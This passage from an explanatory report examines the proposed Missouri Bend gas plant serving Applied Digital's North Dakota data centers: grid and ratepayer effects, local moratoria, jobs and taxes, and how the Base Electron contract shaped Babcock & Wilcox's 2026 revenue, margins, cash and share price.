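Building the plant near the campus should keep this difference small if both connect to the same market. Central North Dakota has two markets. Bison will join the Southwest Power Pool, while Montana-Dakota belongs to the Midcontinent Independent System Operator. If Missouri Bend connected to the Southwest Power Pool, its electricity would have to cross between the two markets, which would add charges and another source of delay.

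Timing is a bigger problem, because Montana-Dakota Utilities said Applied Digital expected initial operations at Polaris Forge 3 in August 2027, about three years before Missouri Bend could start. At full output, the plant would produce nearly three times what the campus needs. The other 770 MW would have to go to other campuses, an expansion near Center or the wholesale market.

### Applied Digital's other suppliers

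Applied Digital has arranged electricity for all three of its AI campuses in the state without Missouri Bend.

| Campus | Supplier | Maximum supply | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1, Ellendale | Montana-Dakota Utilities | 350 MW | Agreement runs to August 2030 |
| Polaris Forge 2, Harwood | Cass County Electric, with power from Minnkota | 280 MW | Regulators approved the substation and line in April 2026 |
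| Polaris Forge 3, Center | Montana-Dakota delivers energy that Applied Digital buys | 430 MW | Announced in June 2026, subject to regulators' approval |

The Ellendale agreement expires at about the time Missouri Bend is meant to open. Applied Digital could then try to replace some of Ellendale's supply with electricity from Base Electron, though it would still need a utility to deliver it.

At Harwood, the main requirement was a stronger grid connection. The state commission unanimously approved a substation and a 1.74-mile, 345-kilovolt line that Minnkota will own, News From The States reported. The project's cost had risen to $110 million from the $75 million reported in March. Minnkota officials told the commission that Applied Digital would pay for it up front, at no cost to other customers, according to KVRR's *North Dakota utility regulators approve power project for data center*.

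Cass County Electric's *May Editorial* compares the campus's 280 MW load with the 4.5 MW peak of a large hospital of similar physical size. The rural cooperative's chief executive, Paul Matthys, said the campus would roughly double its peak demand. He also said the campus would be "first off and last on" in a disruption, meaning Applied Digital must cut its use when the cooperative asks and switch to diesel generators (Minot Daily News, *Data center developer invests east, looks west*, 2026).

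Applied Digital has also applied for air permits for its own generating plants at Ellendale and Harwood, which are separate projects from Missouri Bend. State officials opened the Ellendale draft to public comment in May 2026 (Thorton, 2026, *Air Quality Effects Analysis (AQEA) for Applied Digital Corporation ELN Generation Plant*) and the Harwood draft in June (Thorton, 2026, *Air Quality Effects Analysis (AQEA) for Applied Digital Corporation FAR Generation Plant*), each for about a month.

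### Who might pay through their bills

Mike Swartz, who lives within two miles of the Harwood campus, accepts that North Dakota has surplus electricity and low prices. But he said in Route Fifty's *Data center dilemma* (2026) that he expects the surplus to disappear within three years if developers build all the data centers they have proposed.

Data centers elsewhere in the state have affected the power system differently. Applied Digital's Ellendale site uses surplus regional power that had been contributing to higher bills. At Williston, the Atlas Power data center strained an already congested part of the grid and contributed to higher energy costs. Randy Christmann, who chairs the Public Service Commission, said he "cringed" when he learned of the Williston project after its completion.

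Applied Digital and its utilities cite Ellendale, where Scott reported that Montana-Dakota's partnership with the company had credited $38.4 million to North Dakota customers over three years. Minnkota said Applied Digital was paying for grid improvements at Harwood that the area would have needed anyway, and Matthys said the campus would not raise existing customers' rates.

The Dakota Resource Council, an environmental group, does not oppose data centers as such, but its director, Scott Skokos, worries that farmers and other members of rural cooperatives could pay higher rates or take on financial risk to serve a very large customer. At Harwood, the up-front payment for the substation addresses part of that concern, but it does not cover the risk that the campus closes early and leaves Minnkota with power plants or power purchases it no longer needs.

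Ellendale's savings may not recur in Oliver County, because they depended on spare power and on how Montana-Dakota shared the proceeds. The new agreement instead protects Montana-Dakota's other customers by making Applied Digital pay for its own energy. A campus buying up to 430 MW could still raise wholesale prices for everyone. About three years later, Missouri Bend would lower them again by adding supply.

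President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, announced in March 2026, calls on large technology companies to "build, bring, or buy" new generation and pay for the power lines they need. Missouri Bend fits the first part of the pledge. Sheri Haugen-Hoffart, a member of the state commission, said she would watch how it worked in practice.

### Land, air and local control

A petition in Oliver County drew 918 signatures. The petitioners objected to the loss of farmland, and to noise, light, truck traffic and air pollution. They called the county a prime location for data centers and asked for a six-month moratorium, rather than a permanent ban, so that local officials could write rules first.

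After a five-hour meeting in March, the county commissioners agreed to impose a 180-day moratorium on data centers, with an option to extend it. It was the county's third in 15 months, according to *North Dakota Moratoria* (2026). The commissioners lifted the first in March 2025, and the second expired that summer before the county had adopted an ordinance. Applied Digital responded that it was still looking at opportunities in the area "where the right conditions exist for long-term investment".

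The third moratorium was due to end around September 9 unless extended. Applied Digital announced its June agreement with Montana-Dakota for Polaris Forge 3 without waiting for the moratorium to end. The moratorium covered data centers, not power stations, but it mattered to Base Electron because the data center is its customer.

The plant will face more scrutiny than the campus it serves. A data center developer in North Dakota needs only local permission and faces no formal environmental review. In 2025, state representative Anna Novak proposed requiring data centers to obtain a state certificate as well. Applied Digital and several electric cooperatives opposed her bill, and legislators turned it into a study of large power users. Christmann wants the commission to advise local governments about the grid before they decide, without the power to veto their decisions.

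Some of the anger is about secrecy. Harwood officials knew about Applied Digital's plans months before residents, who learned of the project only weeks before the planned groundbreaking. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Aaron Birst, who directs the state's Association of Counties, said some business information should stay private but saw no competitive harm in disclosing a project's basic footprint.

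Farmland is also a concern elsewhere in the state. Perry Rust, a landowner near the site of Minnkota's proposed gas plant, told legislators in October that energy projects were taking valuable land out of production. Kimball Banks of Mandan raised the same issue in testimony recorded in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Center Committee*. A power station takes up relatively little land, if Bison's 240 acres are a guide, but pipelines, transmission lines and the campus would add to that.

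The Missouri Bend plant would burn gas day and night in the same county as the data center, whereas most of a data center's emissions usually occur at distant power stations, except for those from its backup generators. The state's air permit would limit the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions, and residents would normally have a chance to comment on a draft permit.

### Jobs and taxes

Hamman estimated that construction would employ about 300 people on average and briefly peak at about 1,000 in 2028. That peak would equal more than half of Oliver County's population, so many workers would have to commute or find temporary housing. The finished plant would have 60 to 70 full-time jobs, and Applied Digital expects about 200 more at Polaris Forge 3.

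Applied Digital uses its Ellendale campus to show what Oliver County might gain. It told local newspapers that the campus had become the largest property taxpayer in its county. In the Beulah Beacon's *Powering North Dakota* (2026), the company said Ellendale had projected $600,000 in sales tax for a full year, then collected $380,000 in one month after Applied Digital began buying locally. Those purchases were for construction, so sales tax revenue should fall once the buildings are complete.

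Property tax would be a longer-term source of revenue for Oliver County, but how much it would collect from Missouri Bend depends on the plant's assessed value and any tax breaks. In September, Ellendale's mayor, Don Flaherty, joined an Applied Digital official on a panel that promoted data centers as a source of population growth and a larger tax base, according to KFGO's *Officials tout population growth, larger tax base, other benefits of data centers* (2026). Wes Klein, a rancher in neighboring Mercer County, wants more public reporting of tax breaks for data centers.

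### The Harwood vote

Harwood's planning board and city council had approved the campus unanimously in September 2025. KFGO's *Harwood Mayor Blake Hankey speaks during public hearing on data center* reported that residents at the hearing objected to pollution, the campus's closeness to homes and habitat loss for the endangered rusty patched bumblebee. Officials removed three opponents from the meeting. The council later gave final approval to the zoning change and building permit, KFGO reported.

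Harwood was the only place where the data center industry won a local ballot measure on November 3, 2026, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, all of which would restrict data center construction in some way, so Harwood's voters presumably rejected a restriction. The exact question on their ballot is unclear. Applied Digital had been building there for about a year by then. The result has no legal force in Oliver County, about 200 miles to the west, where the county commissioners decide zoning.

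## March to December 2026: the project's effect on Babcock & Wilcox

B&W's revenue more than doubled, from $138.9 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $319.7 million in the second quarter of 2026. Base Electron accounted for $100.7 million of the new total. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of the work, rose by only $5.2 million. By early November, B&W's shares cost less than on the day it announced the project.

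B&W was due to publish its third-quarter results on November 9, 2026 (Earnings Whispers, 2026). On November 13, *Insider Buying* (Lincoln, 2026) still listed the August results as the company's latest.

### How the contract becomes revenue

Under percentage-of-completion accounting, B&W records revenue as it spends money on the job. Suppose it expected the contract to cost $2.2 billion. After spending $121 million, or 5.5% of that, it would record:

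$2.4 billion × 5.5% = $132 million

Its profit to date would be $11 million. The revenue in this example is close to the real figure for the end of June, $131.7 million, but B&W has not published its expected cost.

The profit depends on that estimate. If the expected cost of the boilers and turbines then rose by $50 million and their fixed price stayed the same, the $121 million would be only 5.4% of the new total. B&W would have to reverse about $3 million of the revenue and profit it had already recorded.

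Revenue can therefore arrive before any construction starts, as it did here.

### A 2026 contract in the 2025 backlog

B&W reported a backlog of $2.8 billion at the end of 2025, 470% more than a year earlier. Fintool linked the increase to the full notice to proceed, which B&W announced in March 2026, but Base Electron had not yet signed the full agreement on December 31, 2025.

B&W published its 2025 results on March 4, the same day it announced the full notice, and probably counted the contract in the year-end total. If so, most of that $2.8 billion was work B&W won after the year ended but before it reported.

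Without the contract, the backlog would have been about $400 million. The 470% increase implies a backlog of about $490 million a year earlier, so the rest of B&W's order book had probably shrunk.

The total fell to $2.73 billion at the end of March and $2.6 billion at the end of June, as B&W completed work faster than it won new orders. Base Electron accounted for almost $2.3 billion of the June total and all other customers for roughly $330 million, less than the $393.5 million B&W had before the project. In March, B&W was pursuing more than $12 billion of possible work, according to AllMind's *Earnings call transcript*, but by June none of it had become another order the size of Base Electron's.

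### The first two quarters

The table compares figures from Babcock & Wilcox for the first half of 2026 with those for the same period of 2025, in millions of dollars.

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 148.6 | 138.9 | 214.4 | 319.7 |
| Revenue from Base Electron | 0 | 0 | 31.0 | 100.7 |
| Gross profit | 27.8 | 41.5 | 43.5 | 46.6 |
| Gross margin | 18.7% | 29.9% | 20.3% | 14.6% |
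| Operating profit or loss | −1.8 | 7.0 | −1.7 | 11.8 |
| Net profit or loss | −22.0 | −58.5 | −76.9 | 14.3 |

B&W's net results are a poor guide to how the work went. Its loss in the first quarter of 2026 included a non-cash charge of $70.2 million for the customer's warrants, and its second-quarter profit included a $5.9 million gain on them. Without that gain, B&W would have made about $8.4 million that quarter.

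Operating profit rose by $4.8 million from the second quarter of 2025. B&W's interest expense fell by $6.0 million, from $11.0 million to $5.0 million, so lower debt improved the result more than the extra work did.

The second quarter may also have been unusually busy. Analysts had expected revenue of only $197 million. At the end of June, B&W expected to turn 16% of its backlog into revenue in the rest of 2026, or about $208 million a quarter. New orders for parts would add to that, but analysts expected third-quarter revenue of only $214.6 million, a third less than in the second quarter.

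### Does the work pay well?

B&W's gross margin fell from 29.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 14.6% in the second quarter of 2026. The company has not published a margin for the Base Electron contract, but its accounts give some limits on how much of the fall the contract could have caused.

If B&W had made no gross profit on Base Electron's $100.7 million, its other work would have earned the whole $46.6 million on revenue of $219.0 million, a margin of 21.3%. That is still well below the earlier 29.9%. For the other work to have kept its old margin, B&W would have had to lose about $19 million on Base Electron in one quarter, which seems unlikely under a mostly cost-plus contract.

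A more realistic assumption is that B&W earns a 10% mark-up on its costs for Base Electron. The contract would then have brought in about $9 million of gross profit, and the margin on everything else would have been 17.1%. On that basis, Base Electron explains only 2.5 percentage points of the 15-point fall.

Comparing only the second quarters exaggerates the decline, however. B&W's margin was just 18.7% in the first quarter of 2025, so the second quarter's 29.9% was not typical. Over the first six months of the year, the margin fell from 24.1% in 2025 to 16.9% in 2026. If B&W made no profit on the Base Electron contract in that period, the margin on its other work would have been 22.4%, and the contract would explain most of the fall. If B&W earned a 10% mark-up on the contract, it would explain about a third.

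Some of the decline in margin comes from the mix of work. Replacement parts usually earn a higher margin than large projects, and B&W's parts revenue stayed at about $60 million while the rest of its revenue more than tripled. Parts fell from 44% of total revenue to 19%. But this shift could explain the whole decline between the two second quarters only if parts earned a margin of about 65% and all other work earned 3%. B&W's projects or construction must also have become less profitable.

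Construction for other customers is a plausible cause. B&W's construction revenue rose from $41.8 million to $102.9 million, and little of that can have come from a plant where site work had not begun. The shortage of skilled workers had already raised B&W's costs on at least one other project. Management was much more positive about the quarter as a whole, and Babcock & Wilcox (2026) called it "another strong quarter" at the start of the August call.

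The warrants also reduce the margin slightly. B&W deducted $4.1 million from its revenue for them in the first half of the year.

B&W's profit targets also suggest that its margin on the contract is modest. In March, after the contract was signed, B&W raised its 2026 target for adjusted EBITDA to between $80 million and $100 million. Its November target, which excluded the project, was $70 million to $85 million. If the whole increase came from Base Electron, B&W expected an extra $10 million to $15 million. Kenneth Young had earlier guessed that 10% to 15% of the project's value would become revenue in 2026, which would be $240 million to $360 million on the larger contract. The extra profit would be about 4% of that revenue.

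A low margin can still be worthwhile if the customer bears most of the risk and pays promptly, since B&W then needs little of its own money to do the work. A low margin becomes a problem if large projects take up the managers and welders B&W needs for more profitable jobs. Construction in Oliver County will require far more labor than the engineering and factory work B&W has done for the project so far.

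### Cash from new shares

B&W had $308.6 million of unrestricted cash at the end of June 2026, up from $89.5 million at the start of the year. Its debt had fallen from $416 million in September 2025 to $277 million, and its assets again exceeded its liabilities.

B&W raised $259.8 million by selling new shares in the first half of 2026, while its operations generated only $0.4 million of cash. The contract had therefore helped B&W's finances mainly by making investors willing to pay more for its shares.

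The timing was good for B&W, which sold 3.9 million shares in the first quarter at an average of about $8.60 and 12.9 million in the second at about $17.40. It also bought back 234,000 shares in the second quarter at a less favorable price, about $21.20 each.

The new cash also made B&W's next debt deadline easier to meet. By the end of June, the company had bought back $23.0 million of its bonds due in December 2026. The $61.8 million still outstanding equaled a fifth of its unrestricted cash. In February, its lenders had extended its main credit agreement to January 2028.

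B&W had not yet had to put up much more security for the contract. In the first half of the year, letters of credit under its US facilities fell from $59.6 million to $39.2 million, and its surety bonds, in which insurers guarantee that it will meet its obligations, fell from $253.4 million to $246.1 million. A customer with a $2.4 billion contract might ask for more security once construction starts.

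### Progress on the plant

B&W had completed 5.5% of the contract, measured by revenue, by the end of June, up from 1.3% three months earlier. The work was engineering, manufacturing and purchasing, since most site work was not due to begin until early 2027.

At the end of June, B&W expected to recognize 26% of its backlog as revenue in 2027 and 58%, or about $1.5 billion, in later years. On that forecast, the Base Electron contract would be 37% to 51% complete at the end of 2027, depending on how much of the later work is for other customers.

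In August, B&W moved the plant's start from 2029 to 2030, but the revenue it expected after 2027 fell only slightly, from $1.55 billion to $1.51 billion. The delay therefore seems to stretch out the later stages of the job, when crews would assemble and test the units, rather than push much more work past 2027.

Manufacturing was ahead of expectations in August, which could add costs. Finished boiler sections need storage and protection from rust until the site is ready, and equipment warranties sometimes start at delivery. Base Electron would pay for the extra storage if it counts as a reimbursable cost.

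### Twenty more turbines

In August 2026, B&W and Siemens Energy agreed to start work on the 20 smaller turbine sets, a gigawatt in total, although B&W had not announced customers for all of them.

Committing to the new sets is riskier for B&W than its first turbine order, for which it already had a customer. B&W is now committing before some of its customers do, as a developer normally would.

The terms are not public, but the Base Electron contract gives a rough sense of scale. Its boilers and turbines cost about $360 per kilowatt. If turbines were half of that, and the smaller sets cost the same per kilowatt, 20 of them would come to:

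1,000,000 kW × $180 = $180 million

That is nearly 60% of the unrestricted cash B&W held in June. B&W would probably owe much less if it stopped the work early, and a customer that signed in the meantime would normally take over the payments.

The argument for ordering early is speed, since a data center developer may choose the supplier that already has a place in the factory's queue. Fifty megawatts is also a size that B&W can use in many projects. The order would be enough for four of its five-unit modular packages or one enhanced combined-cycle project like the one Young described in August.

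A standard turbine is easier to resell than one built for a particular site, which limits the loss if a single customer drops out. Resale offers less protection if overall demand for data centers falls, because B&W would be trying to sell turbines while other developers were canceling their orders. The Base Electron contract could be at risk at the same time.

### The rise and fall of the shares

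B&W's share price was already recovering before the company announced the project. In the second quarter of 2025, B&W sold a few new shares for less than $1.20 each. On November 4, 2025, the day of the announcement, the share price was $3.74 just before the market closed, according to AP's *Babcock & Wilcox* (2025).

The shares rose much further in March. AllMind reported a premarket gain of 64%, to $13.29, while Reuters reported a 23% gain. The two may have measured from different closing prices. By the end of the month, the shares were worth about $14.70, based on the value of two investors' holdings that Lincoln listed.

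B&W's highest share price in the year to mid-November 2026 was $22.03, and the shares were close to that at the end of May, at about $21.60. At the peak, the company was worth about $3.1 billion. That was more than the price of the Base Electron contract and at least 30 times B&W's adjusted EBITDA target for the year, so investors must have expected many more orders.

The price then fell for five months:

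| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| End of June | About $14.10 |
| August 4 | $10.24 |
| October 9 | $5.46 |
| October 12 | About $5.02 |
| November 6 | $3.25 |
| November 12 | $4.86 |
| November 13 | $4.54 |

The August price comes from FinancialContent's *Babcock & Wilcox Enterprises, Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:BW) Stock Quote* (2026), and the October prices come from Garza's *Babcock (NYSE:BW) Stock Falls 8.1%* (2026). The low close on November 6, from Garza's *Babcock (NYSE:BW) Shares Up 10.1%* (2026), was 85% below the peak and 13% below the price on the day B&W announced the project.

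New shares account for little of the fall in the share price. B&W's share count rose 14%, from 130.4 million at the end of 2025 to 149.0 million in early August 2026. The company received close to the market price for the ones it sold, so each existing share represented a smaller part of a company with more cash. There is also no sign of a stock split, which would lower the price without any loss to investors. Lincoln valued the whole company at $661 million on November 13, which implies about 146 million shares, close to the August count.

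The cause of the fall is not established. B&W gave investors some reasons for concern in August, when it reported the lower margin and moved the plant's start to 2030. But the shares had already lost more than half of their peak value by August 4, six days before those results. They roughly halved again by October 9.

"They're losing so much money," the television commentator Jim Cramer said of B&W in August, according to Insider Monkey's *Jim Cramer Notes Babcock & Wilcox (BW) Story Has Not Panned Out*. B&W did report a net loss of $62.7 million for the first half of the year, but the non-cash charge for the warrants was larger than the loss, and its operations made a small profit. Cramer's comment expresses one person's disappointment and doesn't explain why other investors sold.

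Tyler Hamman of Base Electron presented the plant and its schedule in Minot on November 9, the next trading day after the shares closed at $3.25, so the share price does not show that the contract had failed.

The shares gained about 50% between November 6 and November 12. Needham, an investment bank, changed its forecast on November 10, the day after B&W's results were due, so the company may well have reported on time and pleased investors. Needham kept its "buy" rating but cut its target price from $20 to $15, which was still more than triple the share price. Weiss Ratings had repeated a "sell" rating on November 4, and Wall Street Zen had moved from "buy" to "hold" in August.

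Philip Moeller, a B&W director, bought 3,000 shares on November 12 for $13,950. The purchase increased his holding by only 1.25%, so it is at most a small sign of confidence. Situational Awareness, an investment fund that focuses on AI, made a larger investment in the second quarter, when it raised its stake by half, to just over 2 million shares. Those shares were worth $28.6 million at the end of June and $6.6 million on November 6, though the fund may have sold some or all of them by then.
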